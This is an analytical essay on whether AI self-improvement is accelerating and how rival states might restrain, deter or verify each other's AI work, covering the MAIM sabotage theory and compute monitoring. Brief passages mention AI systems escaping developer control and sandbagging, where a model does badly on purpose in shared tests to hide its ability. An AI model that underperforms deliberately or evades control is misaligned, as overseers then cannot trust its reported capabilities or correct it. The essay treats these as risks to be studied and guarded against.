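OpenAI announced the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. According to its later *Research acceleration* (2026), agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Results varied by type of task, with agents succeeding 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35 per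 cent of the time at launching them. In a survey of OpenAI's researchers, the median respondent said they would give up 30 per cent of their team's computing power to keep the agents for three months.

Outsiders have found it hard to check such claims. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, and METR's earlier work had shown that people judge these things badly.

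METR published an assessment of Anthropic in November, after 11 weeks with confidential research, interviews and data on unreleased models. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. It also found that AI could not yet make very large, fully independent contributions to the essential stages of training.

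This estimate is probably the best available, but Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned it and redacted the evidence METR found most useful, on the grounds that it might help competitors. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to look fast.

AI seems much weaker at inventing new methods. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to find a training technique as good as a recently published one that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the published technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. An agent might do better on another technique, but the result suggests that AI has so far sped up engineering more than discovery.

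### Does the loop sustain itself?

Almost any technology helps improve itself to some extent. Engineers use computers to design computers, for example. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore distinguishes feedback loops, which AI has had for a long time, from self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems are enough to keep speeding up progress even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stop growing. The paper disputes the common assumption that fully automating research would guarantee self-sustaining acceleration.

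AI self-improvement speeds up only if AI gets better at research faster than research gets harder. Suppose each new generation of AI does research 1.5 times as fast as the last, but each improvement takes twice as much work to find as the one before. If the first generation takes 12 months, the next takes 16 and the one after that about 21, so progress slows even with no people involved. If each improvement takes only 1.2 times as much work as the last, the intervals shrink from 12 months to 9.6 and then 7.7.

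Nobody has shown which case we are in. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) surveys the experiments and finds that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. The experiments do not yet show that self-improvement reliably accelerates. METR's figures don't settle the question either, because Anthropic's pace could nearly double once and then stay there.

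### AI and nuclear weapons compared

Earlier cases of restraint depended on a few conditions, most of which are worse for AI.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | AI self-improvement | Effect on restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible events | Test explosions and missile flights | Nothing comparable; large data centres are visible, but what they compute is not | Harder |
| Countable units | Launchers, and warheads with inspection | Chips, though better methods get more from the same chips | Harder |
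| Separation from civilian use | Dedicated sites in a narrow industry | The same models and chips serve customers and researchers | Much harder |
| State control of the actors | Governments own the weapons | Private companies do most of the work | Harder to order a halt, but companies reveal more |
| Time needed for breakout | Years for a large build-up | Unknown, and shorter if research accelerates | Harder |
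| Harm to the owner | Mainly accidents and retaliation | The developer might lose control of the system | Easier, if leaders believe it |

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why separation from civilian use matters so much. Their argument extends the transparency-security trade-off. If military and civilian versions of a technology look alike, inspectors have to look more closely to tell them apart. If the technology is also built into much of the economy and the armed forces, a closer look reveals more secrets. AI has both problems, so they place it in a "dead zone" for arms control. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but an inspector of an AI model might need to see its algorithms and training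 data, which are valuable to competitors as well as armies.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this for AI in general but think a project to build superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks) would be different. It would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and the economy would not depend on it until it succeeded. They may be right about a separate government project. But the coding agents that speed up research at OpenAI are close to what it sells. OpenAI values its researchers' use of them at the prices customers pay, and by that measure the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October. A rule against using AI for AI research would therefore have to distinguish between two uses of nearly the same product.

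Private ownership makes it harder for a government to stop work on AI self-improvement. McNamara (2024) notes in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that governments tightly control nuclear weapons but have much less control over AI companies, whose pursuit of profit may conflict with safety. Private ownership also makes secrecy harder. Cold War weapons laboratories did not publish monthly figures on their productivity, but AI companies have to impress customers and investors. Vaynman and Volpe expect major AI breakthroughs to stay fairly public for this reason, but warn that states could hide military work behind the commercial activity.

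Chips are the best candidate for counting. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their manufacture, and McNamara compares tracking them to tracking weapons-grade uranium or plutonium. But a finished AI model is much easier to copy than a bomb. A spy who steals its weights, the numbers that training produces, can run it on any suitable chips. Theft makes the technology harder to contain, though it also makes a lead harder to keep.

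### The trust dilemma

The possible harm to the owner is the strongest reason to think that rivals might hold back. Katzke and Futerman use it to argue that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. The argument goes as follows:

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a rival with nuclear weapons.
2. Governments know this and care above all about their own survival.
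3. A rival that expected to lose the race would therefore have reason to attack the project before it was finished.
4. A system able to defeat the armed forces of a great power could also destroy its developer if it escaped control.
5. Even if the developer kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overthrow their own government.
6. Winning the race is therefore much worse than mutual restraint, so each state would hold back if it were confident enough that the other would.

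Katzke and Futerman borrow the first two premises, without defending them, from people who want the United States to race, and try to show that these premises count against racing. They see three ways for a racing state to avoid an attack. Its rival might not understand what was at stake, but such a rival gives the state no reason to race. The rival might not notice the project, but a project of that size would be hard to hide. Or the rival might still hope to win, but then it would have to be so close behind that nobody had time for safety.

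A decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in AI capability, perhaps through AI self-improvement, because rivals would have time to catch up or intervene if AI improved gradually. A sudden jump would also leave very little time to work out how to control each new system.

In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, their text implies that the racer gets 2 and the other gets 0 (their printed table seems to reverse these). If the rival holds back with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 10*p* for restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) for racing. Restraint is better whenever *p* is above one ninth, so even very poor monitoring might be enough.

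That result comes almost entirely from the assumption that winning is worth only 2. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom they quote, expects the winner to have "complete dominance". If winning alone were worth 8, *p* would have to be above one third. If it were worth 12, each side would rather win than share in restraint, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples also counts against their conclusion. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If both outcomes are equally bad, the United States should build. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent confident that China would hold back too, a much stricter standard than one ninth.

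So the race is a trust dilemma for leaders who believe that winning would probably hurt them. A leader could easily believe that AI brings dominance and that his own engineers can control it, in which case he wouldn't find the argument persuasive. Better evidence of the danger could therefore encourage restraint as much as better monitoring would, if both governments found it convincing.

The first premise may also be false. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to cancel nuclear deterrence. A disarming strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to work at the first attempt, with no realistic test beforehand. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or hide weapons near the attacker. If Fearon is right, losing the race would not put a state at the winner's mercy,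 so states would have less reason to race or to attack a rival's project. But Karl Mueller points out in his chapter that leaders act on what they believe, and a government that wrongly expected to lose its deterrent might still strike.

### The timing test

Restraint also depends on whether a state could detect another's cheating and respond before the cheater gains a lasting lead.

Suppose a lasting lead in AI requires 24 months of research progress at today's pace, detection takes six months, and a response takes nine. These numbers are hypothetical.

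| Pace of the cheater's research (today = 1) | Months to a lasting lead | Months to detect and respond | Margin in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 15 | 9 |
| 1.5 | 16 | 15 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 15 | −3 |
| 4 | 6 | 15 | −9 |

The margin disappears at a pace of 1.6. Cheating also gets more dangerous if the pace rises over time. A cheater that starts at today's pace and doubles it every six months gains the lead after about 11.5 months. When its rival becomes sure of the violation at six months, the cheater has made only a little over a third of the progress it needs, so the threat may still look small.

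AI might help intelligence agencies detect cheating sooner, but governments would still need time to agree on what to do. If research moved at four times today's pace, detection and response together would have to take less than six months, whereas the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar took six years.

People disagree most about whether a lead would last. Vaynman and Volpe expect no substantial gap between the major powers and doubt that anyone could be sure how long a lead would last. If they are right, a cheater's advantage would be temporary, and the threat of ending mutual restraint could deter cheating, as in the repeated games described earlier. But METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict many years of progress in a matter of months. A lead of a few months could then be worth as much as a lead of several years is today, which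 is why it matters so much whether the loop sustains itself.

Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of the collection that a fast, open race might be safer than a slow one, because the most dangerous period is the long one in which neither side knows how close the other is. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed makes companies cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on the race being open as well as fast, but two governments that feared losing would probably become more secretive.

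### Does the nuclear analogy help?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) uses the Cold War as a guide and compares the present to 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. His evidence is Mythos, an Anthropic model that found serious flaws in widely used software, some of them decades old. Anthropic expected others to match it within six to 18 months. Ferguson thinks China could reasonably fear an American cyberattack before it caught up, and might try to take control of Taiwan, where companies make nearly all the most advanced chips. He compares this danger to the Cuban missile crisis and wants the two countries to go straight to the détente that followed, including limits on the spread of models as powerful as Mythos.

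Ferguson calls the analogy "admittedly imperfect", and the differences are large. The American monopoly on the bomb lasted four years, while he thinks a second American company may have matched Mythos within weeks. He also argues that China should want limits now because it is behind, although the Soviet Union waited until it had caught up before accepting them. There is little precedent for his argument, since the side that was behind wanted neither Eisenhower's proposed halt to producing nuclear material nor today's proposed warhead limits. Fear of an attack could still persuade China to accept limits, but probably not ones that kept it in second place.

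Sceptics think the analogy leads governments to copy the wrong institutions. Vaynman and Volpe call proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency "fundamentally flawed", because nuclear inspections worked in an industry that was easy to isolate. They would prefer leading states and companies to agree on markers, such as separate hardware, that make military AI easy to recognise. These markers could help states keep count of AI-enabled weapons, but they would not limit the research that produces better AI. According to Goldstein, Anthropic says that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that the world doesn't have the decades that earlier inspection systems took to build.

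McNamara agrees that AI is easier to copy and harder to define than a bomb, but thinks governments can still borrow methods such as Osgood's GRIT. He suggests that the European Union take the first step, since it is behind in AI and cares less about military advantage. The Union would give up little by doing so, but its move would not show the United States or China that the other was willing to slow down.

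The analogy is most useful for these methods, because they depend more on how frightened governments behave than on what those governments are building. It is a poor guide to monitoring, for which the Soviet biological weapons programme is a closer parallel. Even so, an AI project uses far more electricity than a fermenter, and outsiders can look for signs of that use.

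## Deterring an AI breakout by threatening sabotage

Large data centres are easy to find, and they give off so much heat that they are hard to bury. In March 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, based a theory of deterrence on this weakness. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

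According to the theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a great power will try to stop a rival from building superintelligence alone, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other states therefore have a reason to sabotage such a project before it succeeds, and a government that expects sabotage has less reason to start one. The sabotage could begin with covert interference in a training run and escalate to open cyberattacks, with physical attacks on data centres as a last resort.

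*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) names fully automated AI research as the activity most worth deterring, and distinguishes it from present research, in which AI assists people. The threat of sabotage is not meant for ordinary AI products.

MAIM mainly describes what states would have reason to do, and its simplest version needs no treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't call on anyone to attack. They think the great powers are already close to this position, but they want governments to make it safer. Rivals would discuss which projects they could not tolerate and agree on a ladder of responses to violations, starting with a small one. They would also build data centres far from cities, avoid fortifying them in ways that looked like preparation for a breakout, and gradually let each other verify what the chips were doing.

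### Five premises

MAIM works only if all of these are true:

1. States will see a rival's bid for AI dominance as a threat to their survival.
2. They will notice it in time.
3. They can stop it.
4. The rival believes that they will try.
5. The sabotage won't escalate to war.

A bid for dominance threatens a state's survival only if the winner gets far ahead. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt this will happen. They put China about six months behind the United States in 2025, and a state that falls behind may be able to steal a finished model. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated research could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous capability gap. That depends on whether AI self-improvement keeps accelerating, which nobody knows. Still, a government may fear such a gap without proof that it will happen, and even an ally of the leading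 state would have reason to worry about a system nobody could control.

Noticing the project in time is harder. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that MAIM relies too much on watching chips, computing power and data centres, when new algorithms may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. False alarms are also likely. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it was racing to superintelligence. Spying to follow a rival's progress looks much like spying to steal its methods.

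Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a government that followed MAIM would act on what it thought it saw, so its mistakes would do more damage. They also expect fully automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that China may notice too late if AI improves too quickly. If it improves too slowly, the United States may never get a decisive lead, and China would have no reason to attack.

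Even a well-informed government would have to decide when to act. A missile launch is unmistakable, but an AI company can automate a little more of its research every month. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads rose quickly during 2026 without passing any obvious line. MIRI, a research institute that worries about AI causing human extinction, argues in *Refining MAIM* that deterrence needs a clearly communicated red line, and finds that MAIM falls short of the usual conditions for successful deterrence.

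Hendrycks and Khoja think ambiguity can be useful. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. But a blackout across half the country would be obvious. With AI, both the line and the evidence that someone has crossed it would be unclear.

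Whether states could stop a project depends on how far they are willing to escalate. Hendrycks and Khoja note that security at most AI companies is lax and that the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. States can also rebuild data centres or spread training across many sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that better algorithms and chips will keep shrinking the data centre a dangerous project needs. They conclude that sabotage could slow AI development but not stop it permanently.

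Hendrycks and Khoja would accept a delay. They hope MAIM will last for some years, until states can move to a system with better verification. A saboteur might also succeed without destroying much, because if the United States suspected that China had tampered with a model, it might not trust the model with military work.

A threat has to be believable as well as feasible. Wildeford and Delaney note that governments now see training a model as normal and a missile attack on a data centre as an outrage, and that MAIM would require them to see the training as the provocation. Delaney adds that China has issued many "final warnings" without following through. The reply is that norms change (few people in 1930 would have taken mutual assured destruction seriously) and that small early attacks can show that larger ones may follow.

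Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on knowing who carried out an attack, because the risk of sabotage deters a state no matter who poses it. But they also want to use these small early attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line, which is hard to do anonymously. If a training run fails for no obvious reason, the rival's engineers will probably look for a bug. The saboteur has to identify itself to convey a warning, and that makes retaliation more likely.

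The risk of retaliation is the best reason to doubt the last premise. In 2018 the first Trump administration said in its nuclear posture review that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. The ambiguity that Hendrycks and Khoja praise would therefore also discourage China from sabotaging an American project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that better security will rule out the milder kinds of sabotage and leave only missiles. Defenders of MAIM answer that a race would be dangerous anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this, but say they can't determine whether a race or a deterrence regime carries the higher risk of nuclear war. Delaney also thinks the United States would back down more easily if China offered to limit its own AI at the same time, which China might well do if it were frightened enough to attack.

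Delaney has estimated the probability of each step in a shorter version of the argument. He thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and if it did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is then about 25 per cent. These figures are one analyst's guesses, but even 80 per cent for each step would give only 51 per cent for all three.

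### Why doubt favours an early attack

Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten sabotage to prevent an attack that may never come. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves call this preemption rather than retaliation. Uncertainty therefore works in the opposite direction under MAIM than it does under nuclear deterrence.

Suppose country B thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that A's AI project will let A dominate it. Being dominated would do B 100 units of harm, and attacking the project would do it 10, mainly through the risk of war. B can attack now, or it can wait until it knows what the project is and attack only if it has to, but by then it may be too late.

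| Chance that B can still stop the project after waiting | Expected cost of attacking now | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.8 |
| 70% | 10 | 7.4 |
| 50% | 10 | 11.0 |
| 30% | 10 | 14.6 |

In the row for 50 per cent, for example, the expected loss from waiting is 0.2 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100) = 11. Once the chance that a later attack would still be in time falls below about 56 per cent, B should attack at once, even though the project is four times as likely to be harmless as dangerous.

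A country with missile submarines is close to the top row, because it can wait and still retaliate. Under MAIM, a state that waits may lose its only chance to act. Mazarr says that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to carry out a successful first strike. An earlier RAND critique he co-wrote warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

If A expects an attack, it will want to hide or fortify its project. That would make the project harder for B to stop later, which gives B more reason to attack now. Arnold warns of a preemptive spiral, much like the danger between two bomber forces that are each vulnerable to a first strike. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want projects to stay vulnerable partly to avoid this. But they also want to keep powerful AI away from terrorists, and a company that China can easily break into will be easier for others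 to steal from.

States have carried out preventive attacks, though against weaker opponents. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq then worked secretly on enriching uranium. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which included air strikes in 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. In the early 1960s American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme but decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The record suggests that MAIM would be most dangerous to try between two nuclear powers, which is the case it was designed for.

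Critics at RAND have argued that a state threatened with sabotage may as well continue its AI programme, because it loses the programme whether it stops voluntarily or its rival sabotages it. Suppose stopping is worth 0, success is worth 100, and sabotage fails 10 per cent of the time. If sabotage does no harm beyond ending the project, going ahead is worth 10 on average. To deter the state, sabotage would have to do further harm worth more than about 11. MAIM is therefore mostly deterrence by denial, and it needs either very reliable sabotage or a serious risk of something worse. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat could still push a determined state towards slower and less risky methods, and make it spend money on protection that it would otherwise spend on research.

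Sabotage may also become routine instead of remaining a threat. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the competition between the United States and China, starting with a prisoner's dilemma that they play once. Both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in equilibrium they sabotage each other. The result depends on the assumed payoffs, but it shows that rivals can have good reason to sabotage each other while both keep racing.

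### Whether governments think this way

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that "key stakeholders have to already believe in MAIM for MAIM to work". If the US doesn't believe that China sees superintelligence as a mortal threat, it won't expect sabotage and will continue its AI development. China might then attack even though the US never understood the warning. Nuclear deterrence has the same weakness, but after Hiroshima everyone could see what a nuclear weapon does, while the power of superintelligence is still a prediction.

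There isn't much sign of this belief so far. Mazarr wrote in 2026 that neither government seemed to be thinking in these terms. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there. By most accounts, Chinese experts saw the competition as gradual and thought that using AI across the economy mattered as much as having the best model. Delaney reports that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that present methods will lead to superintelligence. This makes a Chinese attack less likely for now, but it also makes fear of an attack less likely to restrain the United States.

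Official American statements have mostly been about winning. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a project like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, and the government's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. A Chinese planner could reasonably read either as evidence of a bid for dominance. China might also see such a bid in a private company's work, even if the US government had little involvement. Patell and Guest quote research that found Chinese military writers treating Google DeepMind's achievements as an extension of American state power.

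War games give some support to MAIM. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a game in which teams play governments and technology companies during an AI race. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI", and the game's developers said this had become a growing concern. However, the players had chosen a game about an AI race, so they already accepted much of what real leaders would have to believe for MAIM to work, and they didn't face the consequences of a real war.

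### Promises instead of threats

If fear of domination could start a war, the two sides might try to reduce that fear. The trailing state would promise not to sabotage its rival, and the leading state would promise not to use its lead to destroy the other. Both promises are easier to keep if each side trusts the other to keep its own.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects, while still watching each other and investing enough not to fall far behind. He doesn't expect these promises to be enough, so he relies mainly on resilience. Each country would disperse and protect its data centres, strengthen its cyber defences and prepare its society for accidents and misuse of AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also aims to deter conflict through resilience,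 and draws on the measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War.

Mazarr favours protecting data centres, while the defenders of MAIM advise against it. If AI improves gradually and no country can win suddenly, a protected data centre is like a missile submarine, because it removes the temptation to strike first. If one project could bring sudden dominance, protecting it is closer to building a missile defence before launching an attack. Mazarr expects gradual and uneven progress, with discoveries that take years to test and manufacture. If he is right, his plan is safer, but he concedes that a single clear threshold on the way to superintelligence could change how both governments behave.

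A promise not to sabotage would also be hard to check, since the mildest kinds of sabotage are the easiest to deny. This is another reason to rely on good defences, because a state that can withstand small attacks doesn't have to respond to every suspicious failure.

Patell and Guest focus on the promise not to dominate. Hendrycks and Khoja say that states cannot trust their rivals with superintelligence, and Patell and Guest object that this ignores the possibility of building trust deliberately. They argue that restraint is in America's own interest, because a preventive war would be terrible for the United States even if it won.

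Their case is much stronger when the rival is uncertain. Suppose China sees a 50 per cent chance that AI can bring dominance, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then use it against China. The combined risk is 12.5 per cent. With the losses used earlier (100 for being dominated and 10 for attacking), doing nothing has an expected loss of 12.5, so attacking looks better. If American promises lower the last probability from 50 to 30 per cent, the expected loss falls to 7.5, and China should hold back. The promises would then prevent an attack even though China still sees a 30 per cent chance that the United States would break them.

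As AI improves, the same promises become less adequate, so the United States would have to be more convincing even as it had more to gain from lying. If the first two probabilities rise to 90 per cent, for example, the third has to fall below about 12 per cent.

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States combine several modest measures: giving Congress more control over first strikes and covert action, limiting the secrecy around weapons that AI helps to design, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. The details would matter. One earlier war powers bill covered combat by members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. It might not have applied to a first strike with AI-designed weapons, which could involve no soldiers and end within hours.

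Stronger commitments are possible, but much less likely. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. But the United States might be able to recapture the chips, or might no longer need them once it had won. No American government is likely to accept such an arrangement unless it thinks war is close.

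The strongest promise would be one the United States could not break, for instance because its AI systems would refuse to help dominate another country. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably. The refusal would also have to persist in every later system those models helped build, and a model that passed on its rules might be dangerously hard to correct if the rules turned out to be wrong. Finally, China would have to be confident that the systems it knew about had these limits and that the United States was not running others in secret.

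## What can be seen of a rival's AI work

China could look for a secret American AI system only indirectly, by looking for the chips that ran it. A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, and thousands of chips together need a large building and a lot of electricity. The quantity of compute is therefore the easiest part of a rival's AI work to monitor. Learning what the chips are doing is harder, because the same machines can train a new model, answer customers' questions or run AI research. Algorithmic progress, which means finding ways to get more out of the same chips, is even harder to see, because a new method may be a few pages of code that never leave the building where somebody wrote them.

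How much a state can learn also depends on its rival's consent. Without that consent, the state can still watch from outside. With it, the state can also look at what the rival chooses to show or use access that both sides have agreed to.

### Watching without consent

Large data centres are fairly easy to spot in satellite images. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study from the Federation of American Scientists, describes the signs: a very large hall (often with a pale, flat roof), an electrical substation, rows of backup generators, and cooling equipment. In its two cases, in the United Arab Emirates and in Memphis, Tennessee, the images didn't always match what the companies had announced. Satellite images don't show how many chips are inside or what kind they are. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks the industry, count the cooling units and their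 fans because cooling is a good clue to power use, as one of them explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

Thermal images can show whether a site is running. SatVu, a company that sells them, has published one of a bitcoin-mining centre in Texas in which the heat of the working equipment is visible. But heat alone doesn't show whether a site is being used for AI, since bitcoin-mining computers give off heat just as AI chips do.

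These methods get much worse as sites get smaller. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) measure size in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 of these chips draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and has cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. At 1,000 chips, the cooling could belong to a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The sample is very small, and intelligence agencies may do better, but nobody had tried to hide those sites. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 chips or even 100,000.

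Electricity records would help a state detect a rival's AI work, but a foreign state usually needs the utility's cooperation to get them. Even with the records, a steady 10 MW load might come from a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine.

Sales records cover more chips than photographs do. According to Epoch AI figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, public sources link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, though Epoch has traced only 15 per cent to specific buildings. Further work could probably trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. A state that wanted to hide chips could buy them through intermediaries.

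None of this reveals much about AI self-improvement. Published models reveal more, because outsiders can test them and compare the results with the compute the developer probably had. A surprisingly good result suggests better methods, as DeepSeek's did in January 2025. But this evidence arrives after the work is finished, and a company could keep its best model unpublished for its own research. A spy on the right team could report that such a model exists, but no government can count on having one there. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states can't reliably get detailed knowledge of each other's computing, so watching from outside is of limited use for checking it.

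### What a rival might choose to show

A state can also declare its data centres and invite its rival to inspect them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from MIRI, describes a register that would serve this purpose. It would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected, and it would be updated every 90 days. Inspectors could then count the chips at a declared site and compare the serial numbers with the manufacturer's records.

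Declarations make cheating riskier, even though a cheating state would leave some chips off its list. If a rival found an undeclared site, it would have strong evidence of bad faith, whereas today the site is just another data centre.

Shared test results could show how good a rival's models are at AI research, but the rival could hold back its best model or have a model do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Outsiders would learn more from records of how fast a company's research is going. METR's assessment of Anthropic is probably the closest thing so far to an inspection of this kind, though a Chinese official would have little reason to rely on a study that Anthropic commissioned and partly redacted.

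### One cluster in numbers

Suppose a state has 10,000 H100-equivalents in one data centre, drawing about 10 MW. Scher and colleagues assume that such chips do low-precision arithmetic at half their top speed, which comes to about 990 trillion operations a second each. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so in a month the cluster performs

10,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × (2.6 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

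Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3. The table shows how quickly the whole cluster, or a hidden part of it, could reach that limit.

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Share of the cluster | Power | Operations in 30 days | Time to reach 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100% | 10 MW | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1 MW | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 12 days |
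| 100 | 1% | 100 kW | 2.6 × 10²³ | 4 months |
| 16 | 0.16% | 16 kW | 4.1 × 10²² | 2 years |

A hidden tenth of the cluster could therefore break the limit in 12 days while drawing so little power that satellites would probably not detect it. The full cluster of 10,000 chips is only about 0.05 per cent of the world's stock.

A state could also cheat inside a declared cluster by running secret work alongside the permitted work. The limit of 10²⁴ operations is 4 per cent of what the cluster can do in a month. Inspectors who accounted for its work to within 5 per cent might miss a violation, and in a cluster ten times as large they would have to be accurate to within 0.4 per cent.

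Power is also an imprecise guide to the number of operations. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* estimates that a site with 16 MW for its computing equipment has the equivalent of 20,000 H100s, or 0.8 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. At that rate, 10 MW would support 12,500 H100 equivalents, compared with 10,000 at 1 kilowatt each.

These figures all go out of date as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 3,300 in one year, 1,100 in two and 370 in three. If automated research produced two years of progress in one, the number would fall to 1,100 within a year. A government could then count every large cluster correctly and still miss a smaller one capable of the same result.

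### Checking chips, workloads and staff

With agreed access, inspectors could examine what the chips do. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide this job into checking that declared work matches its owner's description and follows the rules, and checking that nobody is doing undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. They describe six largely independent sources of evidence, which they call layers, three of which are technical.

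Security features inside a chip could record traces of what it runs, which could be analyzed without revealing the model. This could give the most precise evidence, but each side would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the chip's design. China, for example, might suspect that an American chip had a back door.

Network taps are separate devices that intercept the data passing between chips and check it for anything that doesn't fit the declared work. Both sides would inspect the taps before installing them. Some versions could work with existing chips, which matters because replacing millions of chips would be slow.

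The other technical method uses power meters and similar sensors. The owner declares what each job was, and inspectors rerun part of it on computers they trust to see whether the result matches. They then check that the declared jobs add up to the total computing estimated from the sensors. A cheat might disguise forbidden work as permitted work, or overstate the size of a permitted job and use the leftover computing for forbidden work.

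The remaining three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work, all of which depend on people. They need little new technology, but a state could weaken them by choosing loyal staff and limiting how many people know about a violation.

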